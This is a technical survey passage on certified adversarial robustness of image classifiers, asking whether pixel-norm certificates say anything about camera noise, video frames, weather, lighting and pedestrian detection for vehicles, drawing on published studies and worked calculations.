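An L2 radius means little without the image size. A radius of 1.0 allows a uniform shift of 4.6 grey levels in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.66 levels at 224 by 224, and 0.1 levels at 1920 by 1080. The same certified radius therefore covers a smaller uniform change in brightness at higher resolution.

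### What fits inside a ball

The error from rounding pixel values fits easily within certified bounds. A camera that stores each value as one of 256 levels is off by at most half a level per value, and for a 224-by-224 colour image these errors typically produce an L2 distance of about 0.44.

Sensor noise stays within both balls only when the scene is bright. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N between exposures, so one that collects 10,000 varies by 1%. If the camera records that pixel as mid-grey, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels. Because each frame has its own noise, two frames of a motionless scene differ by about 1.8 levels at a typical value. Over the whole image, the L2 distance between them is 2.7 and the largest difference in any value is about 8 levels, which puts them at the edge of both balls. At dusk, a pixel that collects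 400 photons and amplifies them to the same brightness has five times the noise, and the L2 distance between frames rises to about 14. These calculations assume an ideal sensor. Real cameras add electronic noise and remove some noise in software.

Only mild compression stays within these bounds. The root-mean-square error per value must be below 2 grey levels for an L2 radius of 3, and below 0.66 for a radius of 1.0. Compression may also exceed the L-infinity limit of 8/255 at a single value near a sharp edge, even when the rest of the image is almost unchanged.

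Exposure changes have to be very small to keep every pixel value within 8/255 of its original. If pixel values are proportional to the light received, up to 3% more light stays within that bound. In L2, 1% more light moves a mid-grey picture by 1.9. Photographers often adjust exposure in steps of a third of a stop, which is 26% more light and moves the same picture by about 50.

### Pixel distance and human sight

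Gilmer and colleagues argue that pixel norms are a poor proxy for what people see, and that shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any pixel norm. The norm is large because each value next to an edge takes on its neighbour's value. A camera bolted to a car shifts its picture by more than one pixel whenever the car rolls over a bump. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations.

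Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also differ greatly in appearance. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by Wang and Bovik in which some such images look almost identical to the original and others look badly damaged. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes more generally that closeness in a pixel norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

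Enlarging the ball does not solve this problem. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that other researchers had failed to break with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They altered only the background (pixels more than two steps from any bright stroke), so a person could still read every digit. The classifier got every altered image wrong. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. They note that a ball big enough to include the altered images would also contain images of other digits.

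*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a learned distance that runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS follows human judgement more closely than pixel norms do, but it makes similarity depend on a second network, which may have errors of its own.

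### Distances between images of different classes

Requiring a classifier to give the same label throughout a ball around an image makes sense only if the true label is constant inside that ball. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this on four image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the L-infinity distance to the nearest image with a different label, then compared the smallest of these distances with the perturbation budget that researchers usually give an attacker. The collections included MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet, here shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels).

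| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. The last column gives the largest radius at which balls around differently labelled images cannot overlap. This radius exceeds the usual budget in every row, though only by about half for SVHN.

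Yang and colleagues prove that with such a gap, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. By the triangle inequality, an image within r of a picture of a dog is at least r from every image of any other class. A rule that chooses the class of the nearest image therefore labels it a dog. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of present training methods, not because the task requires it. They also trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% under attacks of the usual size. It had seen the test images during training, so the result shows that a network can represent such a rule, but not that a network can learn it from ordinary data.

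*OCCAM* (2024) checked for a cruder problem, identical images with different labels. It reports 4 among 40,000 images of Tiny ImageNet, 8 among 40,000 of ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 of CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10. This supports the view that benchmark collections are clean, but the theorem needs a gap of 2r between images with different labels, which is a much stronger condition than that they not be identical.

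The separation between classes holds for the closest pairs of images, and we can infer little from it about typical pairs. Comer, Jacobson and Hoffmann (2021), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Along Sparse Graphs*, computed pixel distances between photographs from selected ImageNet classes and found that two images of the same class lie almost as far apart as two images of different classes. If the values in two unrelated photographs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, their L2 distance at 224 by 224 is roughly 137. A certified ball of radius 3 is therefore tiny compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs of the same kind of object. However, when Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled images fell, so the closest pairs in the real data tend to share a label.

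Curated image collections also make norm balls look more reliable than they are, because most of their pictures show a single object that fills much of the frame. Suppose a road camera at night records a distant pedestrian in dark clothes who takes up 10 by 30 pixels and is 5 grey levels lighter than the road behind. The frames with and without the pedestrian differ by 5 levels in L-infinity and by 0.59 in L2, both within the usual limits. If a network correctly reports an empty road and is certified there at 8/255 in L-infinity, it is guaranteed to report an empty road when the pedestrian is present too, which is an invariance error. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security, and that manoeuvring self-driving cars needs a much broader notion of robustness.

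### Distances between successive video frames

Successive video frames give the most direct measure of natural change, because nobody edits them and the scene has almost no time to change. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the L-infinity distance between 10,000 pairs of frames taken 66 milliseconds apart in YouTube clips. The mean distance was 213 grey levels out of a possible 255, with a standard deviation of 49. Only 1.6% of the pairs fell within a budget of 16 levels, which is twice the 8/255 in the table.

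A distance of 213 levels means that at least one value in the image changed by most of the range between black and white. Any sharp edge that moves by a pixel or more can cause this, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 metres in 66 milliseconds. L-infinity is the harsher norm here because a single value out of many thousands sets the distance. The 213-level distance alone shows only that the L2 distance is at least 0.84, but based on the arithmetic for a moving edge, a typical pair probably lies well outside an L2 ball of radius 3 too.

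Gu and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which the network labelled the first frame correctly and the second one wrongly. Fewer than 0.01% of these lay inside the ball of 16 levels, compared with about 1.6% of all pairs, so errors were much rarer among close pairs. Pairs that close probably come from nearly motionless shots, which are also the easiest to label. This is evidence against the claim that certificates cover natural changes, because a proof about one frame seldom extends to the next, and when it does, there is hardly an error to prevent.

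In the same study, robustness between video frames correlated across 24 trained networks at 0.97 with robustness to small shifts of the picture and at 0.96 with robustness to changes of colour saturation. The correlation was 0.65 for random pixel noise, the change most like those inside a norm ball. This hints that the frames differ more by shifts and colour changes than by pixel noise.

A change of label between frames far apart in L-infinity would be excusable if the frames really looked different. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) used human reviewers to check for this. The study took 3,139 frames from as many videos and collected up to ten frames on either side of each (about 0.3 seconds). Four annotators then discarded every neighbour that showed significant motion, blur or a changed background, and kept 81% of the pairs. A network counted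 as correct on a set only if it labelled every remaining frame correctly. Certified accuracy uses the same worst-case rule, but over the ball instead of a set of real frames.

Across 45 classifiers, the median accuracy loss relative to the single starting frame was 16 percentage points on one video collection and 10 on the other. The best networks lost 14.6 and 8.2 points. Three detectors lost between 12.5 and 15.7 points on the usual detection score. In one example, a detector recognised a fox in one frame and called it a sheep in a neighbouring one. The detectors' loss was still large when the researchers ignored the labels and scored only the position of the boxes.

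These losses overstate the danger to a vehicle in one respect. A single bad frame makes a whole set of about 20 count as wrong, while a tracker would often compensate for it. Gu and colleagues counted errors at one fixed distance in time, and their best networks lost only about 3% of their accuracy. Both studies found that networks change their answers between neighbouring frames. Human reviewers confirmed that the frames Shankar and colleagues kept look alike, and Gu and colleagues found that most neighbouring frames lie far outside the usual L-infinity balls.

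### Attackers without a pixel budget

Even if natural changes mostly fall outside the ball, a certificate might still protect against an attacker who has a reason to stay inside it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such an attacker by sorting attackers according to what they are free to do. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen. A spammer needs the advertisement to get through, but can build the image from nothing. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can show it anything.

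They then searched for a real product, service or system that someone would want to attack and where the altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original, and in 2018 they found none. In several cases subtlety would help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection or letting him deny the act, but if a subtle change failed, he could make a more obvious one or start from a different image. Examples from earlier papers didn't meet the criteria either. One paper had proposed number plates with tiny alterations that defeat traffic cameras. A human may review the photograph and could still read the plate, so a driver would do better with a spray that overexposes it. The altered stop sign, the most popular example, fails for similar reasons.

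The critique's simplest argument concerns the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an image that the network gets wrong. Every defence Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable to it, because each makes some errors on ordinary test images. Many defences make these errors more common, which makes the system easier to attack this way.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained by Yang and colleagues got 6.2% of test images wrong, and a robust one trained with TRADES got 15.5% wrong. An attacker who submits random test images therefore needs about 16 attempts on average to fool the ordinary network and about 6 to fool the robust one. If the attacker may alter each image by up to 0.031 in L-infinity, the robust network does better, getting 48.6% of images right while the ordinary network gets none right.

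Which network is more accurate overall depends on p, the share of images that such an attacker alters. The two are equally accurate when 93.8(1 − p) = 84.5(1 − p) + 48.6p, so the break-even p is about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a break-even share of 7.1%. No carmaker expects an attacker to tamper with one frame in six, so the critics are right on this point.

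Ian Goodfellow objects that an easily repeated error may matter more than its rarity suggests, and his objection applies to this count. His example is a well-known attack that computes one altered copy of each image. Such copies are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet they fool most undefended networks. If an error under attack does 100 times the damage of an ordinary one, the break-even share in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 16% to about 0.2%. That weighting is an assumption, but it shows that the test set attack settles the matter only if all errors count equally.

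### The ball as a minimum test

Defenders can reply that nobody meant the ball as a model of weather, lighting or traffic. Gilmer and colleagues themselves report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the error rate within a norm ball as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate. It is easy because an image very close to a labelled one can inherit its label, so a computer can test any number of such images without a person labelling each one. The measurements by Yang and colleagues support this shortcut for clean benchmark pictures, but the faint pedestrian shows where it can fail.

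If pixel-norm robustness is treated as a minimum test, the distances in this section are no objection to it, because a minimum test is supposed to be easier than real conditions. A network that changes its answer when every pixel value moves by less than 8 grey levels has failed on a change that most people would hardly notice. Mangal and colleagues call pixel-norm robustness a minimal requirement in this sense. Yang and colleagues, who develop robust training methods, acknowledge that pixel-norm changes cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

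The reply answers the charge that the ball is unrealistic, but it makes the test hard to use as a screen. Engineers normally use a minimum test to reject the worst candidates and keep the rest. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels 93.8% of unaltered images correctly but fails this test completely, so engineers using the test would reject it in favour of a network that makes more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. For a vehicle, that choice makes sense only if passing the test brings some benefit outside the ball. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to others. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training directly on the measure and seemed not to protect against other kinds of change.

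## What robustness near known images implies about new ones

Mathematicians have proved several results that link robustness inside a ball to errors outside it. The tightest of them concerns random pixel noise.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) studies the error set, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The analysis adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of a clean image that the classifier labels correctly, and assumes that the noise never changes the true label. The share of noisy copies that land in the error set is μ, and the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is d.

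If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, μ determines d exactly. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A copy crosses the boundary when this variable exceeds d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives

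$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

When the error rate μ is 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. Randomized smoothing uses the same formula, σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), with the vote share in place of 1 − μ.

The noisy copies lie much farther from the original image. Each value adds about σ² to the squared distance, so a typical copy of an image with n values lies about σ√n away. At σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.17 for three values and 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that fails on one in a hundred random changes of length 5.54 therefore has an error 24 times closer. A random change is almost entirely parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker can move straight toward it.

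The distance to the nearest error also grows very slowly as the classifier improves. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.60.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples departed most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. Because the search can miss the closest error, the measured distances are upper limits. With noise of σ = 0.08, a network labeled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts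 a boundary at a distance of 0.246. A search for one chosen label found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

The formula also gives the noise accuracy needed for a given radius. For the nearest error to be at least 1.0 away with σ = 0.25, the network may fail on at most one noisy copy in about 31,000. Current training falls well short of such accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise of σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, the network failed on at least one noisy copy in a thousand, which under the flat-boundary formula puts an error within 0.31 of each of those images.

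### A theorem for boundaries of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, removes the assumption of flatness. Suppose an error set of any shape contains a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half. If the set is widened to include every image within a distance t of it, the inequality implies that it contains at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ) of the copies. A flat-sided set contains exactly that share. Setting the expression to one half shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies therefore have an error within about 0.23.

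This theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from the nearest error, but not how far the clean image can be. Suppose a classifier is wrong on every image farther than 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture and right on all others. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies go that far. A typical copy is 5.54 from the clean image and 0.17 from the nearest error, which is within the theorem's limit, while the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. A certificate around the clean image is compatible with almost any error rate in noise, because practically no noisy copy falls inside the certified ball.

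Certificates around the noisy copies reach much further. By the same theorem, if more than half of the copies are at least r from every error, the error rate over all the copies is at most Φ(−r/σ). With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, that is one in 3.5 million. An engineer could draw 100 noisy copies and try to certify the correct label on each at radius 0.5. If 70 of the proofs succeed, it is almost certain that more than half of all copies would pass. Plain testing would need about ten million noisy copies without a failure to support the same claim. Certificates of radius 0.5 can thus limit the error rate among copies that lie about 5.54 from the original image, which is the best theoretical argument for certification. The result covers only one image under one kind of disturbance, and the noise in the example is about four times as strong as the ideal camera's noise at dusk.

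The argument does not extend to weather or lighting, because both results rely on Gaussian noise spreading equally in every direction. Fog adds smoothly varying brightness and reduces contrast, so it shifts the image in only a few directions. An error rate in fog gives information about the boundary only in those directions, and no comparable theorem converts it into a distance to the boundary. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks did better on noise but worse on fog and low contrast.

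Robustness to small changes need not carry over even to Gaussian noise if the boundary is far from flat. Ford and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained to resist L-infinity changes to handwritten digits. In noise of σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The L-infinity-trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels any change too small to cross the threshold, but strong noise pushes many pixels across.

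### Generalisation bounds and the number of cells

A more ambitious theorem covers all future images and not only noisy copies of one. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, cut the space of labelled images into K cells, fixed in advance. They call a learning method robust if, within every cell that holds a training image, the loss on any possible image differs from the loss on the training image by at most ε. Suppose the n training images come independently from the same distribution as future images, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

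$$|\text{true error} - \text{training error}| \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The two terms limit two ways in which the training error can be misleading. The ε term limits how much worse the network can do on other images in a cell than on the training images there. The square-root term limits how far the training set can over-represent some cells and under-represent others.

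Certificates can help establish that ε is zero. Xu and Mannor show that this holds if the network's label stays constant within a distance γ of every training image, and each cell is at most γ wide and contains one true label. Constant labels in small balls around the training images would then guarantee that the network does about as well on new images as on the training images, which is the strongest form of the natural-change and reliability claims.

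K, the number of cells, is too large for the bound to be useful. Their example uses the L2 norm, but the cells are easier to count in L-infinity. For a certified radius of 8/255, each cell can be at most 8 grey levels wide, so the range of each value must be split into 32 slices. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 32^3072, or about 10^4,624, cells. Bringing the square root down to 0.1 takes about 139 training images per cell, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. The bound is therefore far greater than 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no classifier's error rate can exceed 1.

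*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) improves on this by replacing K with the number of cells that the training images occupy, leaving K only inside a logarithm. Real images probably crowd into a small part of the space, and if the cells' probabilities fall off quickly enough, the number of occupied cells grows only with the logarithm of n. This is a large gain, but the bound is still too weak to be useful for cells the size of the certified balls. With 10^4,624 cells, the logarithm of K is about 10,650, and the uncertainty term would be about 1.5 even if all 50,000 training images shared a single cell. Wider cells would lower that term, but the network would then have to keep its label across each wide cell, which no available certificate can prove.

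Than, Phan and Vu (2024) show in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that the ε term also has a defect. Because ε is the worst case over all occupied cells, one cell that contains both a right and a wrong answer can push it to 1. They prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier whenever the classes overlap somewhere. Their bounds weight each cell by its share of the training images, so a few bad cells have little effect.

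These bounds were computed for 20 ImageNet networks, using 10,000 cells and 50,000 validation images. The bound based on the worst case inside each cell ranged from 1.33 to 1.53, so it was vacuous for every network. The bound based on the average change in loss inside each cell ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, and the one based only on the average error in each cell ranged from 0.44 to 0.63. The most accurate network has an error rate of 0.159, and its best bound is 0.444.

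The successful bounds are informative, but they offer little support for certification. They succeed because they use average behaviour instead of worst-case robustness, the property that a certificate proves. Than and colleagues estimated that average behaviour from labelled validation images. Anyone with 50,000 labelled images can count errors without using a bound and, at the same 99% confidence, estimate the error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

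### Global Lipschitz guarantees

A network's margin has Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d. Any image with margin m then has a certified radius of at least m/L. In the two-pixel network used to explain bound propagation, the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of L-infinity distance anywhere in the image space. The image (0.6, 0.4) has margin 0.6, so its certified radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15, which equals the true radius.

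This is a global guarantee, since one number covers every image, including those no engineer has seen. A car could compute the radius for each camera frame from a single run of the network. But as with any certificate, a wrong label can get the same radius as a right one.

Limiting errors as well again depends on having known images nearby. Than and colleagues quote a bound of this type by Hou and co-authors. Roughly, the true error is at most the training error, plus a term proportional to the Lipschitz constants and the cell diameter γ, plus √(K/n). Smaller cells reduce the second term, but the number of cells K can grow as fast as γ^(−d), where d is the number of dimensions.

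Suppose an engineer has a million training images and wants √(K/n) to be 0.1. That allows 10,000 cells. For a two-dimensional input, 10,000 cells give 100 slices along each axis. For an input with 3,072 values, they are enough to split the ranges of only 13 values in half, leaving the other 3,059 undivided. Two images in the same cell could then be almost as different as any two images, so the Lipschitz constant gives no useful limit on how much their scores differ. If camera images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, fewer cells are needed, but halving even 20 dimensions takes about a million.

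*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a weaker property, probabilistic Lipschitzness. It requires the Lipschitz limit to hold with high probability for two inputs drawn at random from those met in use, given that they lie within a stated distance of each other. This fits reliability better than a worst-case requirement does. But two independently chosen photographs are almost never within a certified radius of each other, so for camera images the property would describe pairs that hardly ever occur.

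### Adding up failures over the operational profile

Safety engineers want a failure rate for the conditions a vehicle will meet. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, compute one directly from the operational profile. They cut the input space into cells so small that each should have a single true label. For cell i, they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in the cell, and the probability λᵢ that the network mislabels an input that does. The probability of a wrong label per input is then

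$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Here is an invented example in which each row stands for a large group of cells.

| Conditions | Share of use | Wrong labels within the group | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 1% | 0.0009 |
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.01 | 30% | 0.0030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0048 |

Low sun on a wet road makes up 1% of the driving and causes more than 60% of the errors, which also suggests that testing is most useful there. In a companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that testers who ignore the operational profile are likely to use their budget on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

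A certified cell enters the sum with a failure rate of λᵢ = 0. Zhao and colleagues stress that this holds only if the certified label is the true one. For unexamined cells, they suggest a conservative failure rate of 1. The sum then gives the same upper limit on the failure rate as before, 1 − q, where q is the share of images encountered in use that fall inside correctly certified balls. Supporting a claim of at most one wrong label per 100,000 images requires q to be at least 0.99999. Even that rate allows about one wrong frame an hour at 30 frames per second.

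This calculation has one advantage over testing, which is that nobody has to label the new images. To support an error rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300,000 independent images, all labelled correctly by both people and the network. With certified balls, a program only has to check that each of the 300,000 images falls inside a certified ball, because the image then takes its true label from the ball's centre.

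Very few new images would lie inside a certified ball. The most favourable known image is perhaps the same camera's frame from a moment earlier. In the YouTube clips that Gu and colleagues measured, 1.6% of frames lay within 16 grey levels of the frame 66 milliseconds before. If every earlier frame had a correct certificate of that radius, and those were the only certified balls, q would be 0.016 and the proved upper limit on the failure rate would be 98.4%. Dashboard video may give a somewhat different share, but nothing suggests a share near 0.99999.

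Partly certified cells do not help either. An engineer could count the certified part of a cell as safe and the rest as failing, taking all images in the cell as equally likely, as Zhao and colleagues do. But a certified L-infinity ball that spans 99% of the cell's width in each of 3,072 values fills only 0.99^3072 of its volume, about four parts in 100 trillion, so almost the whole cell would count as failing.

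Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rates by sampling instead of proving them. Their method works best on a problem with two input values, where they cut the input space into 62,500 cells. It estimated an error rate of 0.49%, but the network got 1.8% of test points wrong. On CIFAR-10 they could not cover the whole input space, so they compressed the images to 16 numbers and examined the 23,000 most probable cells. At 6.7 seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. The estimated error rate was 23.4%, and the test error was 8.5%.

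Some of these estimates are above the test error and others are below it, even though the method assumes that the data come from the operational profile. In the two-value problem, a plausible cause is that many cells contain no labelled point, and the method gives those cells the label the network itself most often predicts there. A region that the network consistently gets wrong then counts as free of errors. The paper acknowledges that relying on the network's own label is a strong assumption. On CIFAR-10, a plausible cause is that the method counts failures on random pixel changes around the images, which real inputs seldom resemble. The paper concedes that the variation inside a real cell should reflect things like lighting.

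The sum also shows that a system can be reliable without certificates in the strict sense. If one image in a billion inside a cell gets the wrong label, the cell adds almost nothing to λ, but a proof for the whole cell is impossible. Zhao accordingly associates worst-case robustness with security and measures safety by probabilistic robustness, the share of randomly changed copies that keep their label. The guide also calls the step from such local figures to the reliability of a whole system an "open research question". For a road vehicle, part of the difficulty is that the basic model treats successive inputs as independent. Successive camera frames are not independent, so errors may come in runs that a tracker cannot bridge.

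### When a correct proof guarantees a mistake

Invariance errors, in which a network keeps its answer although the true label has changed, can make a certificate misleading. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that no radius avoids both these errors and excessive sensitivity. A small ball leaves out harmless changes to which the network may still react, while a large one includes changes that alter the meaning of the picture.

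A better distance measure would not easily solve this. If some measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, an engineer could classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

Researchers tested the argument on handwritten digits, using a network that others had proved to have a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. An automated method made 100 altered digits within that radius, using the most similar digit of another class as a guide. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The network kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them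 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the 87% figure overstates how often the network is right within that radius.

Training for robustness made networks worse at recognizing when an altered digit had become a different one. On digits whose meaning people agreed had changed within a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new, correct label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Networks trained for larger radii matched people's labels less often, and the effect appeared even below a radius of 0.1. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem, but the robust networks still did worse than the ordinary one on the digits whose meaning had changed.

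Handwritten digits are simple, and the radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 10 and 13 times the usual L-infinity budget for photographs. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, the L2 change was 19, well beyond any radius researchers now certify. But road images contain small objects, including people, and they point out that the conflict must arise wherever images contain small objects, since a small L2 change is enough to cover one.

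A distant pedestrian might take up 4 by 10 pixels of a colour frame and differ from the road behind by 0.1 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Erasing the pedestrian changes 120 values by 0.1 each, which is an L2 distance of √(120 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1. If a network correctly reports an empty road and has a certificate of radius 1.2 around that image, the certified ball also contains the image with the pedestrian in it, so the certificate proves that the network will miss the pedestrian.

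A height of 10 pixels is realistic for a person if the software shrinks the camera image before passing it to the network. In a frame 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall is 10 pixels high at about 33 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 28 metres to stop, assuming one second of delay and firm braking.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Size in pixels | L2 change that erases the pedestrian, contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 |
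|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 4 × 10 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 16 m | 8 × 20 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 8 m | 16 × 40 | 4.4 | 13.1 |

Radii of this size are achievable, since smoothing already certifies about 40% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1.0. In bright light, two frames of a motionless scene at this resolution differ by about 2.7 in L2, so any L2 ball that covers ordinary camera noise also includes the disappearance of a person 33 metres away. An L-infinity ball with the usual budget of 8 grey levels excludes that change, because the pedestrian differs from the road by about 25 levels. But it includes the disappearance of the faint night-time pedestrian described earlier, who is only 5 levels lighter than the road.

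Using certified accuracy as a score makes the conflict worse. A network that detects the pedestrian cannot have a certificate of radius 1.2 around the image of the empty road, so that image counts as a failure at that radius. A network that misses the pedestrian can be certified on the same image. An engineer who compares the two networks by certified accuracy on pictures of empty roads would prefer the one that misses the pedestrian.

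Zhao and colleagues' method has a partial safeguard, which assigns a failure rate of 1 to any cell whose data include two true labels. This works only if the data include both versions of the scene. A more direct precaution is to keep the radius below half the distance to the nearest image with a different true label, the limit that Yang and colleagues' distances set for benchmark pictures. For the pedestrian at 33 metres, the limit is an L2 radius of 0.55, which allows the brightness of the whole frame to change by about a third of one grey level.

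## Experiments on whether pixel-norm robustness carries over to weather, lighting and new objects

Fog, low sun and unfamiliar objects change pixels by far more than engineers can certify against today, so certification can help with them only if robustness to small pixel changes carries over. Researchers can test for this by training several networks on the same images, varying only the training method, and comparing them in conditions that none has seen.

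Most of these experiments did not involve certified networks, so it matters how each network was trained. Ordinary training teaches a network to label clean images correctly. Noise training first adds random Gaussian noise to the images and produces the base classifiers for randomized smoothing. Adversarial training searches the ball around each image for the change that increases the network's loss most, then trains on the changed image. Certified training uses bound propagation to bound the worst loss in the ball and reduces that bound, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust.

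### Gains on noise and losses in fog

These experiments usually use a corruption benchmark, a set of test images that software has degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather and compression at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the best known. In 2019 Ford and colleagues tested uncertified CIFAR-10 networks on fifteen corruptions. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly, averaged over the five severities. The last two rows are averages calculated from their figures.

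| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All fifteen | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Snow, brightness, fog and contrast only | 90.0 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
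| The other eleven | 71.3 | 81.4 | 82.6 |

Both kinds of robust training improve the benchmark average by about five percentage points. That average mostly reflects noise, blur and digital damage, which make up eleven of the fifteen corruptions. On the four corruptions that most resemble weather and lighting, the ordinary network is more than ten points better than either robust one.

The ordinary network's lead widens as conditions get worse. At the most severe contrast setting, it labels 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 55.3% for the adversarially trained network and 19.4% for the noise-trained one. In the thickest fog, the figures are 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%. The effect on ImageNet is similar but milder. Training on noise of σ = 0.4 raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog.

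Ford and colleagues still found corruption tests useful for detecting flawed defences. Several published defences had seemed to resist adversarial examples only because they caused the algorithms that search for such examples to fail, and other researchers later broke these defences. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed the flaw.

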